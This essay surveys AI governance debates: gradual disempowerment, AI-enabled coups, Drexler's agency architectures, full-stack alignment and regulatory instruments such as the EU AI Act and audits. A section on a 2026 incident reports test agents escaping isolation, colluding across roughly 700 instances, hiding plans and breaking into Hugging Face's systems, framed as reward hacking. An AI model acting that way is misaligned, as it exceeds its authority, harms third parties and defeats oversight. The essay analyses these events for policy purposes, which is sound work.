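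Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that safety is not a property of a model. A model drafting a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a legitimate business or a scammer, so no test of the model alone can show that the email is safe. Their argument is convincing for this kind of misuse, but less so for a system that would pursue harmful goals of its own wherever it was used.

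### Why institutions serve people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes more capable. They assume that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, but only under certain conditions. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because these systems depend on them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

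The next premise is that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, art and companionship. Firms and states that use it will do better than those that don't, so the need for people will shrink. Kulveit and colleagues infer that institutions will then have less reason to serve people, and that votes and consumer choices will lose some influence.

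They add that losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that earns its money with few workers can spend some of it on lobbying, and a state that taxes the company instead of wages has less reason to resist that lobbying. Large amounts of AI-generated content can also change what citizens think they are entitled to. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they cannot reverse the change.

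The last step, from handing work to AI to losing power, needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand over work may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a ministry that lets AI process every pension has not lost control if it could hire clerks again within a year.

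The result also depends on how strongly the three areas are connected. Suppose that AI directly removes 10 of every 100 points of human influence in each area, and that each point lost in one area costs another k points in each of the other two. The loss in each area then settles at

10 / (1 − 2k)

People lose about 17 points if k is 0.2 and 50 if it is 0.4. If k is 0.5 or more, the loss grows until they have no influence left. These numbers are invented too. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that k is above zero, but nobody has measured it.

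Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they count only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their say may strike, organise or vote for restrictions. If each lost point provokes enough resistance to win back r points, the loss becomes

10 / (1 − 2k + r)

With k at 0.4 and r at 0.3, it falls from 50 points to 20. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate present trends but assume present attitudes will stay the same. On this reading, their co-evolution model contains a fixed-institution model of politics, in which the economy and the state change but citizens never learn to resist.

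He also expects people to react before the technology arrives. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". His argument suggests that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A frightened government might respond to unrest with AI surveillance, which would make r negative.

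### Whether aligned assistants would prevent it

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic argued that the problem would not be existential if developers could align an AI system with a single person. People would ask such a system what would happen if a company or country were run in a proposed way, and would choose something else if it predicted that humans would lose all their power. Shareholders, directors and voters would still have formal control, and none of them would gain by giving it away. They could take organisations that went wrong to court. The critic thought this would take little cooperation, because each powerful person's wish to stay powerful would be enough.

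Kulveit replied that even leaders have less control than this suggests. A prime minister or chief executive partly serves the needs of the institution, such as growth or state power, and gets status and money in return. He also questioned who would be asking the AI, and imagined an assistant that tells a citizen her government needs massive reform, then declines to help because its government-aligned overseers would object, and offers her mental health advice instead. He doubted that anyone is seriously trying to align today's systems with individual users.

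Another participant thought that competition would leave no time for advice. When AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to think may not survive. He imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI systems. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while team B asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. He predicted that team A would win and that its humans would lose power.

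The critic rightly asked why both teams couldn't survive. If B's condition slows its growth by 1 percent a week (another invented figure), B has about 59 percent of A's power after a year and 35 percent after two. B can survive at that size if law or deterrence protects weaker parties, as it protects many small countries now, but not if A can crush or buy it. The example therefore depends on an institution that neither of them described.

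Readers also disagreed about what aligned assistants could achieve. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader hoped for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction and act as part of a larger agent instead of pursuing their own aims. He thought they would address disempowerment fairly directly, but admitted that nobody has a technical plan for building them. Another agreed with him, but couldn't tell why Kulveit and colleagues did not. They might doubt that everyone would get such a system, or that it would help if everyone did.

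A state could provide everyone with an AI assistant, as it provides schools, though it would have a motive to keep the most capable models for itself. Even with universal access, an excellent AI representative might do little for someone who has no rights, no money and nothing the other side needs, just as an excellent lawyer can do little for such a client. The critic's case is therefore strongest for people who already own companies or run states, and weakest for those whose main asset is their labour. He was arguing that some humans would keep power, and he agreed that power grabs by humans were a concern.

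### Coups and capital

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, deals with such power grabs. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order or warn somebody. Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance is about 90 percent. (The 1 percent is invented, and real plotters choose their friends carefully.)

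Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation. A leader could replace staff with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which later generations would pass on. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and weapons design to themselves. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

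All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, but none requires alignment to fail. A perfectly aligned system could be aligned with people plotting to take power, and an analyst who checks only whether AI obeys would count it as a success. A secretly misaligned system might help the plotters take power and then take it from them.

A related argument is that capital will outweigh labour even if nobody plots to make it happen. If AI can do nearly all work, people with money can buy results without having to attract talented workers. Workers can no longer gain much by withholding their labour, and clever newcomers can no longer beat rich companies. Restrepo's calculation that labour's share of income could fall towards zero supports the economic part of the argument. The political part is that governments and companies will have less reason to care for people they don't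 need. Edelman and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, many of which have neglected their citizens despite vast wealth.

Norway is the obvious exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong when the money arrives can survive it. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if the state didn't need them to.

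Critics also doubt that money alone is enough to win. Google invented the design behind today's language models and had more cash, data and computers than its rivals, yet it fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is evidence against the argument as a description of the present. It is weaker evidence about an economy with AGI, because the rivals won by attracting talented people, which, according to the argument, would no longer work. The argument also assumes that states will continue to enforce property rights.

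| Argument | Who ends up with power | Does anyone have to intend it? | What protects people now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no person really steers | No | Economies, states and cultures need people |
| AI-enabled coups | One person or a small group | Yes | Soldiers and officials can refuse |
| Capital outweighs labour | Whoever owns capital when AI arrives | No | Workers can withhold their labour |

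Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Because competition drives gradual disempowerment, a government might merge its AI companies into one project that could be more careful. But Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely when there is only one leading project. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers.

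### Drexler's agency architectures

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would manage AI roughly as organisations manage people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence a resource, not an entity, and proposes "agency architectures" that divide a large job among many systems. Several AI systems draft competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose one, with advice from other systems. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks, each with its own authority and budget, while monitors look for problems and planners revise the plan. People reached the Moon through this kind of organisation, although no one person understood the whole project.

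Drexler thinks this would work even with extremely capable systems. Developers train models to perform tasks, not to survive, so he expects a drive for self-preservation to depend on design choices. A system that has to finish a job on time and within budget has no reason to gather resources without limit. To prevent collusion, he would give systems opposing roles, train them differently and restrict their communication. People could then trust the overall structure without needing any single component to be reliable.

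The structure helps less if its components fail for the same reasons. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 percent of dangerous actions get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they all share, about 5 percent do, which is 50 times as many. A company that builds all its monitors from one model is probably closer to the second case.

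Drexler's design also doesn't determine whose plans the systems carry out. The insurer could run its claims department this way, with careful review at every stage, and still underpay the same customers. And the design doesn't guarantee that people will keep making the choices, since a competitor that let AI choose might move faster.

His answer to competition is that AI could make everyone so much richer that racing would become a bad bet. He assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose that a country has half of the world's resources, and that AI can increase the total a thousandfold. It can cooperate and keep its half, or race for 90 percent and risk staying where it started. With p as the chance that the race fails, the two choices are equally good when

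(1 − p) × ln 900 + p × ln 0.5 = ln 500

which gives a p of about 8 percent. If the risk is greater than that, the country should cooperate. The numbers are invented, but they show why Drexler expects abundance to discourage gambling. The calculation assumes that leaders care about how much they have. A general who cares about having more than his rival would reach a different answer, and Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't solve the problem of security. For that, he relies on new methods of verification and defence, and on governments deciding to use them.

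### Aligning AI and institutions together

Edelman and colleagues propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them with what people value. The "stack" is the set of layers between a person and the economy. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, which a social media platform records as daily active users, its advertisers see as ad impressions, and investors see as quarterly revenue. Each layer may serve the one above it faithfully even though none of these measures captures the user's wish for connection.

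They give two further reasons why institutions drift from what people want. People can lose the means to express a shared goal, as when a debate about schools becomes a debate about test scores and nobody mentions creative or well-rounded citizens. Correcting institutions democratically also takes years or decades, while technology changes quickly.

Edelman and colleagues blame part of this on how designers represent values. Economists and many AI developers use preferences, which record that someone chose A over B but not why. If a person spends one evening scrolling compulsively and another with friends, both count as things she wanted. Developers also write principles in ordinary language, such as "be helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could support giving them, refusing, or explaining the subject instead.

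Their alternative is "thick models of value", which are structured to record what a value is for and how it relates to others. In one existing method, moral graph elicitation, a language model first interviews participants. Participants considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but after reflection they said they cared about whether she could talk to trusted, experienced people and connect the choice with her own faith. Participants then judged which value would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair.

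That is encouraging evidence that people can agree on how a chatbot should behave. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because the participants had no money or office to lose. A company that profits from compulsive scrolling may understand that its users would rather see their friends and still have a financial reason to keep them scrolling.

For markets, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers. An intermediary might pay a fitness company for its members' lasting vitality instead of paying a membership fee, which would directly change the company's incentives. But somebody has to measure vitality in a way the company can't manipulate, and enough consumers have to join to give the intermediary bargaining power.

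For democracies, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI representatives that know citizens' values and can negotiate at the speed of AI. If a company's system sought permits for a project that would displace thousands of people, these representatives could respond in time. Edelman and colleagues ask how the representatives could remain legitimate if they act too fast for anyone to supervise them, but don't answer the question. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". The largest gap is political, because companies and legislatures would have to adopt the plan, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that these institutions will stop responding to people.

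### Whether the model has to come first

Many people who work on AI safety would postpone all of this. If a highly capable system has goals of its own and can defeat human opposition, it may act long before employers, armies and parliaments stop needing people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers a future in which AI systems outperform people in more and more areas and may also outnumber them, since AI is built into phones, computers, televisions and cars. If such systems turned against people, it would make little difference how well companies shared their profits.

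The order also matters because AI would help with the later problem. Aligned systems could design better institutions and warn people when one was failing. Misaligned systems could give bad advice on purpose, and every proposal that relies on AI representatives or monitors would fail. Institutions that drift slowly leave time for correction, but people might never recover from a takeover. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi treats the problem raised by Kulveit and colleagues as "Phase 2", which people face only if they survive an earlier phase. He doesn't think Phase 2 will be easy, because humans would have to keep effective control while AI became better than them at essentially everything, by a growing margin.

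The dispute depends partly on how fast AI advances compared with how fast institutions change. Suppose institutions take 15 years to replace so many people with AI that votes and strikes lose their force (again, an invented figure). If a system capable of taking over arrives in three years, institutions will have barely changed, and the system's alignment will decide the outcome. If it arrives in 30 years, people may have lost their influence 15 years earlier and no longer be able to insist that developers align it.

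Gradual change can also be fast. AI could improve in small steps that take weeks each, and institutions could drift within a few years if firms built around AI replaced older ones. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, which widens whenever AI improves faster than that capacity grows. They add that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities and that a wider gap isn't necessarily dangerous, so their comparison can help organise the argument about speed but can't settle it.

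Even if the model has to come first in time, it may not deserve most of the effort. Suppose that model-level alignment has a 20 percent chance of failing, and that if it succeeds, institutions have a 30 percent chance of failing people anyway. The total risk is

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

Halving the risk from models would reduce the total to 37 percent, while halving the risk from institutions would reduce it to 32 percent. If the two risks were swapped, halving the risk from models would reduce the total more. The calculation also assumes that the two improvements are equally hard to make and that the risks are independent. The risks probably aren't independent, because a company under pressure to release a product has less time to align it. So even someone who puts model-level alignment first has reason to care about the institutions that set a laboratory's deadlines.

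### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

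Much of this was the models' own doing, since nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. It connects them with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by means its designers did not intend, and with persistence, which is useful in ordinary work but can make misalignment worse. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents tried to keep their plans secret. These agents failed by the standard of model-level alignment. The roughly 500 agents that took no part are not good evidence of restraint, since some may never have learned of the attack.

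OpenAI's arrangements also failed. It had a sensible reason for switching off some safeguards, which was to let the tests show the models' full abilities, but this made the remaining barriers more important. Agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May. In early July, their activity caused an outage and a security investigation, but OpenAI didn't grasp the scale of the problem. It has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the same models would have been less dangerous under different arrangements, as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety implies. But OpenAI is judging its own guardrails, and a more capable model might get past those too.

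The incident is a warning for Drexler's proposal, because agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to cooperate. It doesn't fully test the proposal, since the agents were all trying to pass similar tests and none had the job of opposing the others. Using AI to check AI also caused trouble. Two METR staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research used models similar to the ones involved to help analyse the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's chief scientist told a reporter that this analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. If three monitors shared this weakness, they would be little better than one.

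Outside checks on OpenAI were weak. The Indian Express reports that the company set the terms of the investigation, limited it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. Companies could also choose whether to report such incidents. OpenAI did report this one, published its own account of the whole two months, and later paused some of its training. Much of this depended on OpenAI's consent, which matters for any analysis based on the assumption that outside institutions will hold a laboratory to account.

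The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Similar behavior in different companies' agents suggests a common cause, which could be the training methods or the competition that leads all the companies to train in similar ways.

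An experiment could test how much the models and the arrangements each contributed. Researchers would repeat the tests in a secure copy of the original environment, using either the July models or models trained to stay within their task, with the product guardrails either on or off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the July models break out in 30 of 100 runs without guardrails and three of 100 with them, while the retrained models break out in two of 100 without guardrails. Either change alone would then have prevented at least 90 percent of the break-outs, so it would make no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data, which would let someone other than OpenAI do the experiment.

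## Designing regulation

In 1980, the British technology scholar David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control", a problem for anyone who wants to regulate a new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

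Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Governments now understand these effects, but so much depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by this stage, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed and obstruct attempts to control it.

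Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and advised governments to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he associated inflexible technology with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A data centre for training AI has all four features. A hospital that subscribes monthly to a diagnostic program avoids them at first, but it will find the subscription hard to cancel if its doctors lose the skill to work without the program.

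Croy objects that flexibility is expensive and that nobody can tell early on how much of it to build in. A government in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because it didn't know it would need to. He would make sure that some of the options under development are correctable, but would not require this of every technology. He also thinks many technologies are at a stage between ignorance of their effects and entrenchment. AI hiring software is probably one of them, since researchers can already compare its choices with those of human recruiters.

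A regulator who assumes fixed institutions can wait for evidence, because she expects her office to have the same powers, staff and public support when it arrives. If she expects institutions to change together with AI, waiting is riskier, because companies and her own staff may have come to depend on the technology by then. But acting early is also riskier on this view, because she may create an agency for a kind of AI that nobody ends up using.

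### Existing regulators and defined products

The fixed-institution approach assigns each AI product to the regulator that already handles that kind of product. Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. An advantage of this approach is that the legislature has already given the regulator its powers, so its decisions have legitimacy. Companies can also predict what evidence the regulator will want, and decades of accidents and lawsuits have tested its procedures.

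In 2022, the American road safety regulator used this approach on Tesla. Tesla's self-driving software had learned from human drivers, and like them it sometimes rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The regulator had the software recalled under ordinary traffic safety rules, without needing a new law on AI.

But Bullock and colleagues, who describe the case, point out that the ban on rolling stops relied on police discretion. Officers seldom fined a careful driver at an empty junction. The regulator can see every rolling stop made by software, so the rule became much stricter in practice even though its wording stayed the same. Bullock and colleagues think automated enforcement could make existing laws oppressive, but it could also expose laws that work only because officials enforce them leniently.

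The approach works less well when a product has no fixed purpose. The same chatbot can draft an advertisement, comment on a rash and write malicious code, and no existing regulator covers all three.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, extends product regulation to AI in general. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the dates for the existing prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

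The EU was not ready to apply its own law. The Council of the EU cites delays in preparing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The European Commission reported that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act. The Commission also missed two deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

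The delay also had a political cause. The amendment is one of ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects from agriculture to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Some delay might therefore have come even if AI had stopped improving.

The amendment took 250 days from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It entered into force six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

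The Commission wanted to link the start of these duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026). Linked dates would have spared companies from duties they did not yet know how to meet, but would also have given any company helping to write the standards a reason to delay them. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

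The delay also gives AI more time to change before the rules apply. At the invented rate of one doubling every four months, a measure of AI would grow 64-fold between the act's entry into force and the original date, and 1,024-fold by the new date. A duty to keep records would still work after that growth, but a technical test written for the systems of 2024 might not.

The timetable could also influence which systems companies sell, though this is only a prediction so far. Article 111 of the act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A vendor therefore has a reason to release a hiring system before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning it afterwards.

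Influence in the other direction is easier to see. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Legislators were responding to people who had started using AI to make such material. For machinery, the EU moved back towards its existing regulators. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the high-risk requirements will move into the machinery rules to avoid two overlapping regimes.

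Officials can change the effect of the EU AI Act through how they interpret it, without any amendment. LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. LawAI adds that American state laws may also be poorly suited to such events.

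### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely much less on control over AI itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They argue that policy should not rest on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has a sound basis for them like the one insurers have for car accidents. They think governments should fund research that reduces the uncertainty and choose measures that help in many possible futures.

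In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary measures. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped companies from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

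They think such restrictions would also fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they believe rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download), then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still make these restrictions ineffective.

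Their main evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in unusual inputs, have been better than people at parts of this work for years, and anyone can get them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, which they had better access to than attackers did. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software, but it later relaxed those controls, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

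Narayanan and Kapoor propose acting now to help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their weaknesses, and to pay outside experts who report flaws. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These steps would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

They do not reject every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. How much a few months help depends on how long the defender's work takes. In an invented example, a restriction that gives defenders four months covers all of a six-week repair to a web browser but only 11 percent of a three-year programme to replace a hospital's computers.

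The weakest part of the plan is the government that has to carry it out. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that the US federal government is bad at this. The essay calls for improving ordinary policymaking, so it doesn't treat institutions as fixed. But if the improvement takes ten years, hospitals will be exposed for most of that time.

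The objection to burdening people who did not cause the harm also doesn't apply to every rule. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in its tests. A rule on how laboratories isolate such tests would restrict the company responsible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise of *AI as Normal Technology* but reaches similar advice. It argues that the policy conclusions may be right because AI is not normal, since a country facing faster attacks must not slow its defences. This agreement covers defence but not how closely a government should supervise AI companies.

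### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues worry about what AI will do to the government that regulates it. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the narrow corridor, which lies between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses society. The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a country stays inside only if each grows in response to the other.

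Industrialisation tested this balance. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic states responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to require changes on a similar scale. They use AGI to mean a system as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work.

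AI could move a country out of the corridor through decisions about individual cases. The American tax authority automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for a rule-based program. This has led to unusually high audit rates for poor families, especially those of Black single mothers. A more capable system might recognise special circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But if it replaces officials, nobody may be left to take personal responsibility for a bad decision or to refuse an improper order.

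AI can also change how government agencies are structured. Scholars call an agency a street-level bureaucracy when its officials meet citizens and use judgement. If software handles the cases instead, the agency becomes a system-level bureaucracy, and power passes to the people who design and direct the software. A minister who wants to punish a region by refusing its benefit claims then needs far fewer people to cooperate. Forethought expects AI to make coups easier for the same reason.

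The remaining channel is democratic feedback. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI systems that predict how a citizen would vote and might one day vote for her. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin matching its owner in 99 percent of cases could be a reasonable proxy when she lacks time.

However, a small error rate can decide a vote. In a hypothetical referendum, 505,000 people favour a proposal and 495,000 oppose it. If each twin has a 1 percent chance of error whichever side its owner is on, about 504,900 vote in favour and the proposal passes. If all 10,000 errors instead fall among supporters, the proposal gets 495,000 votes and fails. Whoever trains the twins could therefore change the result while keeping the promised accuracy.

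In all of these examples, AI strengthens the state or the people who control its software. It could also strengthen citizens and companies, who might use it to hide money, invent identities or produce more activity than officials can follow. If they adopt AI faster than the government does, the state could lose the ability to enforce its laws.

Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping humans in oversight roles, making AI decisions easier to inspect and trying new arrangements locally first. They also want better privacy technology, which would protect citizens from a despotic state but could make a weak one weaker. They acknowledge the conflict and suggest legal procedures for lifting privacy in defined circumstances. A government can't use their theory to decide how far to go, because they offer no way to measure where a country stands in the corridor. The theory is more useful as a list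 of dangers to check before an agency adopts AI.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a more specific safeguard. Because Congress can't foresee every choice an agency will make about AI, the executive branch would need congressional approval before certain high-risk uses. This would restore some of the friction that automation removes, but it would protect citizens less when the president's party controls Congress and votes as the president asks.

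### Who can change the rule

Legislators can choose among several instruments, which differ in who can revise them and how quickly. The simplest is a fixed threshold. In October 2023, an American executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Lawfare, no model had used that many by then. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model built three years after the order could match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model from 2023 with less than a twentieth of the operations, and its developer would not have to report it.

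The threshold also covers more models over time. New America estimates that computing power doubles every six months, or grows 64-fold in three years, so models that exceed the threshold may no longer be remarkable. A president can change such a number with a signature, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

A review date requires an agency or legislature to reconsider a rule at a set time. It gives companies a stable period until then, but it also lets lobbyists plan around the date. *Radical Optionality* argues that experts disagree about what form powerful AI will take, and that delay also has risks. The case for making sacrifices to keep options open depends on assumptions that LawAI lists, including a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who considers that very unlikely should be willing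 to give up less to keep options open.

Illinois's SB 315 uses outside audits. Audits allow the law to state a lasting duty while auditors update their tests for each new model. But a company may choose and pay its own auditor, or limit what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A law should therefore specify auditors' access as well as their independence.

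California's AB 1405 concerns a register of auditors. A register lets the public see who does this work. If the agency that keeps the register can remove auditors, it can respond to a bad audit without waiting for new legislation. Established auditing firms might push for strict conditions for joining, to keep out smaller rivals.

Companies can revise voluntary commitments fastest. Anthropic's scaling policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Yet in November, the company postponed a training run even though no law required it to. Such commitments depend on what the company's leaders want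 at the time, so they can become stricter as well as weaker.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 involves more companies but has the same weakness, because no court can enforce it. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

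The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Instrument | Who can revise it | How fast | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The president or legislature that set it | Days for an order, often years for a statute | Companies that want the number just above their own models |
| Review date | The agency or legislature named in the law | At the set interval | Groups that can afford to lobby at every review |
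| Outside audit | Legislators revise the duty; auditors may revise the tests | Years for the duty, weeks for the tests | Companies that choose and pay their auditors |
| Register of auditors | Legislators, or an agency if the law allows it | Months to years | Established auditing firms |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Days | Managers and investors worried about competitors |
| White House accord | The president and the companies | As soon as they agree, and any of them can ignore it | The companies that signed it |

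An audit law with a review date and guaranteed access looks the most robust of these, because no single party can quietly rewrite it. It is also among the slowest to introduce, but voluntary commitments can cover the period before it takes effect if legislators do not treat them as a substitute.

### One hiring rule in both pictures

Suppose a country requires a person to review every job application that an AI system rejects. If a large employer gets 200 applications for a post, the system rejects nearly all of them, and a recruiter spends six minutes on each rejection, the reviews take about 20 hours.

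An adviser who assumes institutions stay fixed would define an "AI rejection" precisely, have the existing labour inspectorate enforce the rule, and estimate the cost from those 20 hours. She would publish the rule well in advance so that employers could train their recruiters. If inspectors found that reviewers often corrected the system's mistakes, she would consider the rule a success.

An adviser who expects co-evolution would ask what applicants, employers and vendors will do next. Applicants can use AI too, so the employer may soon get 2,000 applications. If it still pays for only 20 hours of review, each application will get 36 seconds, and the recruiter will probably approve whatever the system decided. Vendors may sell software that ranks applicants without formally rejecting anyone, which the rule would not cover. Recruiters who learned the job by approving the software's choices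 may lose the judgement that the rule depends on.

She would therefore define the duty by the result, so that it covers any applicant the employer stops considering because of an AI system's output. Inspectors could submit test applications from equally qualified people and compare the outcomes. She would also require a review when the number of applications per post doubles, in addition to any reviews on fixed dates.

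For the first year, the advisers would agree about most things. Both would require employers to keep records, allow applicants to appeal and give the inspectorate enough staff to read a sample of files. They would disagree about how to interpret the first year's results, which the fixed-institution adviser would treat as evidence that the rule works and her colleague as evidence about behaviour that will change once people have learned the rule.

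### When rules change too easily

Making every rule on AI easy to change has a drawback, because frequent revision favours large companies. Suppose each revision makes a company spend $400,000 on redesigning its product (another invented figure). That is 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 20 percent for one with sales of $2 million. Large companies can also send a lawyer to every consultation.

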